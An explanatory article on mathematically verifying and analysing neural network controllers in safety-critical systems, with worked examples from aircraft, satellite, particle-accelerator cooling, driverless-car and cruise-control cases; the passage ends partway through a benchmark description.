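# Mathematical analysis of neural networks in safety-critical systems: methods, application domains and results

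## What is analysed: the network, its training and the system around it

Mathematical analysis of neural networks in safety-critical systems uses derivation and calculation to establish what such a system will do or why it failed. A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage, as in aircraft collision avoidance, drug dosing or running a power grid. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to data instead of choosing by hand. Engineers usually check a network by testing it on many inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong on a new case. Analysis starts from the equations, and one equation can cover a whole range of inputs.

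### A small network written out

A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a list of further numbers (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, layer i computes

z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_{i−1} is the list of numbers coming in, W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and σ_i is the activation. The input is z_0 and the last z is the output. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Without activations the whole chain would collapse into a single linear formula. With ReLU the network is a patchwork: wherever each ReLU stays on, or stays off, the output is linear in the input, and the pieces meet at kinks.

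The running example is about as small as a useful network can be:

u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x).

The example controller has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output u. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −0.7 and 0.7, and every bias is zero. For x = 2, the hidden neurons output 2 and 0, so u = −1.4. For x = −2, they output 0 and 2, so u = 1.4. This is a research example made to be checked by hand, and no such controller is in service.

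A network in service may have millions of weights, but the same kind of formula describes it. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call learned systems implicit, in contrast to the explicit differential equations of classical engineering. Both descriptions are fair. Anyone with the weights can compute the output for any input, but no physical law determines the weights, so an engineer cannot interpret them directly, as one can interpret a mass or a resistance.

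### Data through fixed weights, and weights in training

Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, write a network as Φ(θ, x), where θ stands for all weights and biases together, and separate two processes. In the dynamics on the network, θ stays fixed and one follows the data from layer to layer, with the layer number in the role of time. In the dynamics of the network, θ itself moves, because training changes it. The basic training rule is gradient descent:

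θ(n+1) = θ(n) − η ∇L(θ(n)).

The loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, so each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η scales the step. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the data.

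Gradient descent on a single weight θ diverges if the learning rate η is too large for the curvature of the loss. Let the loss be ½aθ², a parabola with curvature a. Its gradient is aθ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. If η = 0.1 and a = 15, the factor is −0.5. Each step then crosses the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, so training converges. If a = 25, the factor is −1.5 and each step lands farther away. The limit is a = 2/η, which is 20 here. Chemnitz and colleagues derive the same limit for many weights, with a replaced by the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

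When a network has more weights than its training data can determine, perfect solutions form a continuous set, and the limit influences which of them training can reach. Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate this with two weights whose product should equal 1. They start gradient descent at (2.5, 0.41), almost on the curve of perfect solutions, with η = 0.5, and it moves away and settles on another stretch of the curve. If the loss is ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)², the curvature at a perfect solution is θ₁² + θ₂². Near the start this is about 6.4, above the limit of 4, so training cannot stay there even though the solution fits the data perfectly. At (1, 1) it is only 2. (The chapter prints the loss without the ½, but then no point on the curve would be strictly inside the limit at this learning rate.)

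In safety work, a proof about the dynamics on the network holds for one fixed θ. Retraining the network changes θ, so engineers then need a new proof. The dynamics of the network help explain why training produced those weights.

### The closed loop

Neither process includes the world that the output acts on. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a grid or a patient, and its state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u is the control input. If a network π chooses that input from the state, substitution gives

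x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

This is the closed loop: a single map from each state to the next, with the network inside it. In the running example the plant is

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where x could be the deviation of a temperature from its target. With u = 0 the plant is unstable. A deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and about 6.2 after ten steps. The two branches of the network together give u = −0.7x for every x, positive or negative, so in closed loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). The deviation halves at each step and after ten steps is about 0.001.

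The network in this example takes in a number, returns a number and stops, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is stable. Ullrich and colleagues point out more generally that control engineers define stability for dynamic systems, while most AI systems have been static mappings.

Open-loop analysis studies what a network outputs for given inputs, and closed-loop analysis studies network and plant together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give a formal version of the second task. Their system has a set of possible starting states, a set of allowed disturbances and a fixed number of time steps, and the next state is

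x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ.

Here F is the plant's own rate of change, B determines how the network's output enters the state, ε is any allowed disturbance and δ is the step length. The system is safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within the allotted steps and none enters an unsafe state on the way. Both conditions concern whole trajectories, but an open-loop check covers only one pass through the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, therefore holds that open-loop tools cannot establish that a control system remains safe over time.

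In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study controllers that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, without knowing the plant's equations. They prove that, for some such problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator does worse in operation than on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the plant is stable by itself and the expert keeps it stable.

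The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, such that either expert would destabilise the other's plant. The recordings are not enough to identify which plant the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but copies the expert poorly, and an imitator that matches the expert's data closely enough will destabilise one of them. In simulations of a plant built along these lines, zero control gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned controller. This is a worst case on a research stand-in for a real plant, and the same work shows that ordinary imitation succeeds when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. Still, a low error on recorded data is not by itself evidence that the loop is safe.

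### Terms for checking a network

One function will do for most of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues introduce their verifier with the toy network ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. Subtracting x makes it slightly more awkward:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 − x, for x between 0 and 1.

The ReLU is off for x ≤ 0.5, so y = 3 − x, and on for x > 0.5, so y = x + 2. As x increases from 0 to 1, the output therefore falls from 3 to 2.5 and then rises back to 3.

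A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, for instance that y is never below 2.6. A **counterexample** is an input that violates the specification, such as x = 0.5 here, which gives y = 2.5. Tests at x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would miss it because they return 3, 2.75, 2.75 and 3.

An **over-approximation** is a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. The ReLU term and x both lie between 0 and 1. Treating them as if they varied independently gives a range of 2 to 4 for y. This range contains the true one, 2.5 to 3, but also includes values that y can never take, such as 4.

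A method is **sound** if it never declares a false property proved. From the range 2 to 4, a sound method can conclude that y never exceeds 4. It must return "unknown" for the property that y stays below 3.5, because the range does not prove this, even though it is true. A method that declared y ≥ 2.6 proved based on the four tests would be unsound.

A method is **complete** if it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 achieves this here. The function is a straight line on each half, with its extremes at the ends, so the exact output range is known and any question about it can be settled. Complete verifiers often split the problem in this way, a method called branch-and-bound. This can be slow, since each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*,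 instead call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Even the four-point test meets that definition, so completeness in this sense is of little use without soundness.

The **Lipschitz constant** of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The slope in the example is −1 or +1, so the constant is 1. A sensor error of 0.1 in x therefore changes y by at most 0.1.

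The **Jacobian** is the matrix of local rates of change, with one row per output and one column per input. For example, suppose a layer has inputs a and b and outputs ReLU(2a − b) and ReLU(a + b). At a = b = 1, both ReLUs are on, and the rows of the Jacobian are (2, −1) and (1, 1). Raising a by 0.01 raises the outputs by 0.02 and 0.01. At a = 1, b = 3, the first ReLU is off and its row becomes (0, 0), so a small error in a does not change the first output. The factor 1 − ηa in training and the factor 0.5 in the closed loop are 1 × 1 Jacobians.

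### Proving, predicting and explaining

A proof establishes a property for every input in a set. Liu and colleagues formulate the task as showing that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. The result applies to the deployed network only to the extent that the equations used in the proof describe that network. Szász and colleagues, for example, stress that verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounding.

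Predictive theory derives a network's behaviour before anyone has observed it, usually without guaranteeing it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a body of theory that aims at accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees. It reports that when researchers trained three types of network on a standard set of small images, using all the data at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rose and then hovered at or just above the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, for each learning rate they tried. The learning rate can therefore be used to predict roughly where the curvature will settle. The limit is less clear-cut for stochastic training, for which Chemnitz and colleagues list several competing stability conditions. Another regularity is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad,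 smooth patterns before fine detail, which matters for weather forecasts. These predictions could not certify a controller, but they can help an engineer decide what to examine.

Explanation comes after the event and is the easiest of the three to get wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. By that standard, any correct derivation of a network's output from its equations would explain that output.

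A well-known objection uses the example of a spoonful of salt that someone has put a spell on. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so it follows that this spoonful will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents Michael Strevens's answer, which is to derive the effect from its causes and then remove every premise the derivation doesn't need. The causes in the remaining premises are the ones that made a difference to the outcome.

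An explanation of a neural network's behaviour must show that the behaviour follows from the equations and that changing the supposed cause removes it. In the running example, the deviation dies away because the network's output reduces the factor that multiplies it at each step from 1.2 to 0.5. If that output is set to zero, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step, so the explanation passes. The number of hidden neurons does not explain the decay, because the formula u = −0.7x has no neurons and produces exactly the same loop.

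Predictions about neural networks are easier to check by experiment than predictions in most sciences. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity, since none of the process is hidden. Theory explains their curvature result only in part. The algebra predicts that the curvature of the loss levels off at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the plateau moves as predicted when experimenters change η. There is still no quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why the curvature rises towards that limit.

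A failure in service is harder to analyse this way. Investigators can rerun the logged inputs through the same weights with the suspected cause removed, but this is an open-loop test because the inputs don't respond to the new outputs. In operation, a different output would have led to a different next state, and predicting that state also requires a model of the plant.

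## Which application domains have been studied, and which systems are in service

A systematic review published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence in February 2026 is the best starting point for finding existing proofs and related checks of a particular kind of network. It omits several systems that have flown and most of the evidence behind the systems now in everyday use.

### The 2026 review

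In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to June 2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving or refuting a precisely stated property. The search returned 916 papers. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 46 that reported original experiments and classified each by its best-fitting method.

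| Method | How it works | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | Pass a whole set of inputs through the network and bound the outputs | 12 |
| Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) | Write the network and a violation of the property as logical formulas, and let a solver look for an input that satisfies both | 11 |
| Model checking | Explore the states of a simplified model of the system | 9 |
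| Runtime verification | Check the system against a rule while it runs | 7 |
| Integer programming | Write the network as linear inequalities with on/off variables | 4 |
| Shielding | Correct unsafe actions before they take effect | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | Score every state, and show that some action always keeps the score above a threshold | 1 |
| Risk verification | Estimate from many runs how bad the worst ones are | 1 |

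Most entries in the review's list of domains are types of network, so the list is less useful for finding studies of a particular industry. Eleven studies concern neural network controllers, five concern control policies learned by trial and error, and another five concern perception. Four deal with networks that compute in low-precision arithmetic, and four with recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Based on their descriptions, at least four studies involve aircraft and at least three involve road vehicles.

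Avionics and vehicle control are two of the domains studied. Vidot and colleagues (2022) checked whether a network for a safety-critical avionics system was monotone, meaning that moving an input in a given direction can only move the output one way. They split the input space into pieces and classified each by whether the property held, failed everywhere or failed in part. Bachiri and colleagues (2025) studied a vehicle controller that uses low-precision arithmetic, which solvers handle badly. They replaced its numbers with exact fractions, checked that version, and then allowed for rounding error when applying the result to the original.

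Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies dealt with small or medium-sized networks, and that many had tested their methods only on small benchmarks, not in real-world conditions. Only seven of the 46 explicitly discussed their limitations. The search excluded preprints and required papers to mention testing or traditional verification and to use the words "formal verification" or "formal methods". It would mostly have missed work that explains a network's errors without trying to prove anything. A domain's absence from the review is therefore weak evidence that nobody has studied it.

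### NASA's F-15, which learned in flight

In 2006 NASA began flying an F-15 with neural networks that kept learning during flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes the aim as helping a pilot control a damaged aircraft when the control system is given no information about what has failed. The engineers simulated two kinds of damage. They made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards (small extra wings near the front) responded to the angle of the airflow. They also froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control.

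The networks were tiny. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the roll network 6 inputs, the pitch network 7 and the yaw network 10. Each simply multiplied its inputs B by weights W and added up the results. A conventional controller was already correcting the tracking error, which is the gap between the motion the pilot asked for and the motion that followed, and the network's output was an extra correction on top. The weights changed continuously according to

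dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W).

Z is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning, and the L term pulls the weights towards zero.

Burken and colleagues cite a stability proof for this design, which guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, likewise derive learning rules for such a controller from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along the system's path. A simplified version with one weight shows how the argument works. Suppose that the tracking error e and the weight w obey

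de/dt = −ke + (w − w\*)b and dw/dt = −G(eb + L|e|w),

where b is the network's input, k is a positive constant and w\* is the weight that would exactly cancel the damage. Define

V = ½e² + (w − w\*)²/(2G).

When V is differentiated, the two terms containing eb(w − w\*) cancel, and what remains is

dV/dt = −|e| (k|e| + Lw(w − w\*)).

The product w(w − w\*) is negative only if w lies between 0 and w\*, and it is never below −w\*²/4. So V can rise only while w is in that interval and |e| is less than Lw\*²/(4k). Otherwise V falls or stays constant, so the error and the weight both stay bounded.

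The cancellation works only if the network's correction acts immediately. On the F-15 the correction arrived four or five computer frames late, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. The first equation then contains old values of w and b while the second contains the current ones, so the two terms no longer cancel. Boundedness is also a weak guarantee for a pilot, because it allows an oscillation of constant size.

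The networks improved pitch control when the canards were altered, but tended to make handling worse when the stabilator was frozen. Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, while holding close formation with another plane. The average rating was 4 without the networks and 5 with them, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that there were few ratings, but the flight recordings also show the pilot's stick and the aircraft's motion oscillating out of step.

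Burken and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of inputs. Some included the output of the conventional controller, which was computed from the tracking error. In the one-weight version, suppose b = ce with c positive. Then eb = ce², which is positive whether the aircraft is rolling too fast or too slowly, so this term always pushes the weight in the same direction. Each time the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced a tracking error and the weight grew. A larger weight made the controller react more strongly to the next error. Because this reaction came late, it caused oscillation, which produced more error.

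The redesigned networks no longer took the conventional controller's output as an input. In a test that rolled the aircraft from one bank angle to another with the stabilator jammed, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without networks, about the same or worse with the first design, and 7 with the redesign. The average rating in formation flight improved to 3. The diagnosis is convincing as algebra, but the flights don't isolate the cause, because the engineers had also changed the yaw controller, slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres, made unused weights decay and simplified the thresholds below which the networks ignored errors.

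The case for letting a pilot fly with these networks depended on being able to switch them off. They ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers mainly feared that the computer would suddenly command a control surface to its limit and hold it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a simulation of this failure in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. In the simulation, a monitor disconnected the network when the acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g because of its momentum.

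The engineers therefore added a limiter that places a slowly moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces allow. If the command keeps reaching the edge, the limiter slows it down, and the conventional controller soon takes over. This kept the simulated peak to about 2.3 g. To check the loads on the airframe, they repeated each simulated manoeuvre, starting the failure half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

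All this is now history. The F-15 was a heavily modified research aircraft, and NASA treated the networks as experimental software.

### Spacecraft

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network first controlled the orientation of a satellite in orbit on October 30, 2025. The satellite is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram craft built by two German universities. Its network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rate of rotation and the speeds of three reaction wheels. It passes them through three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and outputs a torque for each wheel. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the opposite direction.

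The network learned entirely in simulation, by trial and error, with the satellite's resistance to turning varied by up to 15% about each axis. On its first run in orbit, it took 114 seconds to bring the error below one degree on all three axes and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The real wheels performed worse than the simulated ones. Some did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and one stalled at low speed in the middle of a manoeuvre, but a later version of the network still reached its target. The satellite calculated the pointing error from its own gyroscope, so the figures show how well the network followed the measured orientation and do not include any error caused by gyroscope drift.

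Separate software protects the satellite from a bad network. It caps the speed and torque of the wheels, and shuts the controller off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second. Conservation of angular momentum shows how much the speed caps do by themselves. If satellite and wheel both start at rest, and outside torques and coupling between axes are ignored, then

satellite's rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia / satellite's moment of inertia.

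The figures published by Djebko and colleagues imply that a wheel at its cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around one of its short axes. Around the long axis the cap is 700 revolutions per minute, but the satellite is much easier to turn that way and reaches about 24 degrees per second. The speed cap is therefore enough for the short axis, while the long axis also needs the shut-off. The calculation does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining. Shutting off is harmless for InnoCube because it collects enough solar power even when it tumbles, whereas an aircraft has no comparably harmless shut-off.

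These flights were experiments of at most 15 minutes each. InnoCube's default controller is a conventional one.

Proofs have advanced further for a spacecraft that is only a mathematical model used for research. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied this model, in which one craft must dock with another in two dimensions. The first network they examined had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow and, in many regions, produced counterexamples, including one in which the craft moved steadily away from its target before turning round.

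They then trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons and simpler activations, rewarded it more strongly for closing the distance, and reduced the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5. For this network they proved that, from every state in a bounded region, either the distance to the target or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount within some number of steps. They measured each as the sum of the absolute values of its horizontal and vertical components. The craft must therefore move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would keep falling by the fixed amount until it was negative, which is impossible.

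The proof covered all 71 pieces of the region, and the number of steps needed was never more than 12. It does not show that the craft docks, because a craft that has begun to approach might turn away again. Mandal and colleagues did not prove docking with this method, but they report that both safe speed and arrival have been proved for the docking problem with a different method, based on functions similar to V above.

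### Process control at CERN

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists several neural networks that researchers are exploring at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. One regulates a cooling tower by imitating a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Others estimate settings for radiation monitors, steer particle beams, or align the crystals that clean up the beam of the Large Hadron Collider.

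The cooling tower has had the most analysis. Lopez and colleagues examined, among other questions, whether the network can ever command a fan speed in a given range. This question is about the existence of a single input, while verifiers are built to prove statements about all inputs. The solution is to ask for a proof of the opposite, that the commanded speed is always outside the range. A counterexample is an input that produces a speed in the range, so finding one shows that the network can command such a speed.

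This check is open-loop, so it cannot establish whether a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" is met. Fink and colleagues add that stating the requirement is often the obstacle in practice, because safety engineers, control engineers and specialists in formal methods express it in different languages. IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, does not consider neural networks for safety systems. CERN's work so far is best seen as preparation for service.

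### Driverless cars and evidence from the road

Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads in American cities. The public case for their safety is based largely on crash rates over many millions of miles. None of the 46 studies in the 2026 review covers a Waymo network, but the search was limited to four libraries, so an analysis may have been published elsewhere.

If a self-driving car has serious crashes independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a serious crash, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. Minor crashes are far more common, so comparing their rate with that of human drivers takes much less driving.

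Unlike a proof, this evidence comes from the real car, road and other drivers, so it doesn't depend on how accurately a plant model describes them. But it describes only an average over the miles driven. It cannot exclude a rare combination of circumstances that always ends in a crash, and it becomes less relevant when the company retrains the networks or moves to a city with different weather.

Some formal work falls between the two. Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), listed under risk verification in the table, run a simulated system many times and record how close each run came to breaking a safety rule. They use these margins to calculate, with a stated confidence, a limit on how bad the worst runs are. They then add an allowance for the difference between the simulator and the real system. Newcomb and Ochoa say the method applies to neural network controllers in general, but a company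 with driving records would still need a figure for that allowance that it could defend.

### Language models in medicine and infrastructure

Large language models generate text from patterns learned in vast collections of writing. When one drafts a medical summary or advises a plant operator, the obvious hazard is a confident false statement. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on such errors for base models, which have been trained only to imitate text.

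Let V be the set of valid texts and E the much larger set of erroneous ones, and suppose that the training data contain only valid texts. Now give the model a sorting test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn as in training, and half are errors picked at random. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this rule sorts a fraction s of the items wrongly, then

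probability that the model generates an error ≥ 2s − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the share of such texts in the training distribution.

Any error that the rule wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all errors are accepted, the model generates them at least a tenth of the time. Valid texts that the rule wrongly rejects have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. If they make up a large share of the training distribution, the model must put the missing probability, apart from the discrepancy δ, on errors below the threshold. Adding the two kinds of mistake proves the bound. For example, if s is 0.1, |V|/|E| is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, at least 17% of the model's output is wrong.

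The sorting test is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, a patient's allergy or the setting of a particular valve. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least roughly the share that occur exactly once in the training data.

A model can avoid errors without violating the bound. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, it is never wrong, but δ is then close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Products used in hospitals or control rooms have usually had further training, and many look facts up before answering, so the figure for a base model does not directly apply to them. A proper test would compare the predicted error rate with errors counted in the product as people use it.

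The 2026 review by Newcomb and Ochoa contains no such test and deliberately excludes false statements by language models. The only study of conversation it covers is by Ferrando and colleagues (2023), who placed a monitor outside a chatbot to check that each exchange followed an agreed protocol. The monitor works only if the chatbot first turns every request into structured data, which many language models do not do. It can detect a step taken out of order, but not a wrong dose given at the right point in the conversation.

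## Turning a hazard into equations and a checkable property

A hazard is usually first described in words, such as "the car might run into the one in front", but a proof needs equations, a set of starting states and a formula. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, helps with the first part of this translation, from the description to requirements. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), analysts decide which losses to prevent, set the system's boundary and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then look for control actions that could be unsafe, work out why these might happen, and derive requirements that rule them out. For cruise control, the loss is an injury, the unsafe action is failing to slow down when the car in front brakes, and the requirement is a minimum gap. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that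 analysts repeat the process after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard can fail too.

The result is still a requirement in words. To make it checkable, engineers must choose a boundary, a plant model, the disturbances to allow, the starting states, the length of time and the formula. They need to choose carefully, because a verifier does not check whether the property is useful.

### The boundary

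A narrow boundary keeps the equations few, which matters because verification is slow. For cruise control the obvious choice is two cars, but some hazards appear only in a longer line. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models on sale in the United States. They treated the cars' software as a black box and fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

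dv/dt = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(v_front − v).

Here v is the car's speed, s the gap ahead, η the gap it keeps at standstill and T the time gap it aims for, while k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts. The full model also includes a short sensor delay. Without the delay, a follower behind a leader at constant speed always settles, so a two-car analysis finds nothing wrong. But the follower damps every rhythmic change in the leader's speed only if

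k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

Gunter and colleagues give k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and T = 1.5 seconds as an example of an unstable line of cars, and these values make the left side only 1.05. A swing in speed that repeats about every 21 seconds grows by about 12% at each car and more than doubles after seven cars.

All seven fitted models amplified disturbances. In a road test with seven identical cars behind a leader, a slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched off. The slowdown grew by about 23% per car if each car amplified it equally. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of later experiments, reports that the time-gap setting strongly affects amplification. This is consistent with the formula, under which T would have to be at least 2.3 seconds to prevent amplification with the same k₁ and k₂.

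### The plant model and its disturbances

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, went through all six choices for a small research racing car that drives along corridors. A neural network steers it using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Their plant model treats the car as a bicycle with four state variables: two position coordinates, speed and heading. This model has few constants to measure and verification tools can handle it, but it is accurate only below about 5 metres per second. The researchers therefore fixed the throttle so that the car never exceeded about 2.4 metres per second. The real car can reach 18 metres per second (40 mph), and the proofs do not apply at that speed.

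Comparing a plant model's predictions with recorded drives will reveal many of its errors, but errors in timing are easier to overlook. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition for verification tools. In one of the competition's problems, a network balancing a pendulum passes if the model updates the network's output every 0.05 seconds and fails if the model updates it continuously.

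Ivanov and colleagues assumed that every laser beam returns the true distance to the wall. In the real corridor, some surfaces reflected the beams away, and the sensor then registered open space. When the researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces, two verified controllers each drove safely in 9 out of 10 runs. With the surfaces uncovered, one drove safely in 2 out of 10 runs and the other in none. Five other verified controllers, trained with a different algorithm, still drove safely in 9 out of 10 runs. The two groups had already differed during verification, when the tool divided the range of starting positions into slices to keep its approximation errors small. Slices 0.5 centimetres wide were narrow enough for the five, but the two that crashed needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, which Ivanov and colleagues interpreted as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to input changes.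 In simulation, deleting five beams near the corner reproduced the crashes. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to address this problem by learning a model of the sensor's errors from real scans and including it in the verification.

It is also possible to allow too much. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of its neighbours will hit it. The proposal, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, therefore assumes limits on what other drivers do. If the car behind has speed v_r and the car in front v_f, the safe distance is

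d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. The formula is the rear car's worst stopping distance minus the front car's shortest.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 and b = 4. If the front car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 103 metres. Assuming a limit of 5 reduces the distance to 69 metres, but the proof then no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than that. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 159 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. A reasonable limit cannot be determined by mathematics alone, and under the proposal, regulators would set it.

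### Starting states and duration

The proof covered seven seconds of driving, with the racing car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to take the first turn and get about halfway along the next corridor. A wider strip would make the proof more useful, but over-approximation errors grow with the size of the starting set, so Ivanov and colleagues had to verify even this strip in slices, which took more than an hour each on average.

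A starting set is too small if the system leaves it in normal use. The racing car gathers speed in the first corridor and enters the second at full speed, so the same proof does not apply from there. If every possible final state had been a permitted starting state for the next corridor, one proof would have covered any number of identical turns.

If the proof covers too short a duration, it ends before the hazard can develop. A simple check is to replace the network with a controller that does nothing useful. If this controller also passes, the property is too weak.

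### The formula for harm

Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities with words such as "always" and "eventually" and attaches time limits to them. The rule that the racing car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls becomes

always, from 0 to 7 seconds: distance to each wall ≥ 0.3.

Conditional rules are riskier because a system can satisfy them without ever meeting the condition. For example, a car that never exceeds 100 satisfies any rule about what it must do if its speed exceeds 100 within 40 seconds, whatever else it does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls recordings of such behavior vacuous and shows how to detect them by checking separately whether the "if" part ever came true.

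Careful reading does not reliably catch errors in a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether sets of formulas would keep an agent in a simple game safe and let it finish its task. On average, they answered correctly 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including faulty ones, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

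Language models can now do much of the work of translating plain-language requirements into this logic. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that strong models do so correctly about 89% of the time at the first attempt. Accuracy rises to 98–99% when the formula is translated back into plain language and the model receives feedback on the formula's meaning. This helps with translation errors, but if the original requirement is too weak, even a perfect translation of it will be too weak.

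### The cruise control benchmark

The adaptive cruise control problem in the 2026 competition is a research stand-in with two cars. Sasaki and colleagues give the same equations for each:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

Here x is position, v is speed, a is acceleration and c is the commanded acceleration, which the car follows with a lag of about half a second. The last term is air drag. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets c for the follower every 0.1 seconds.

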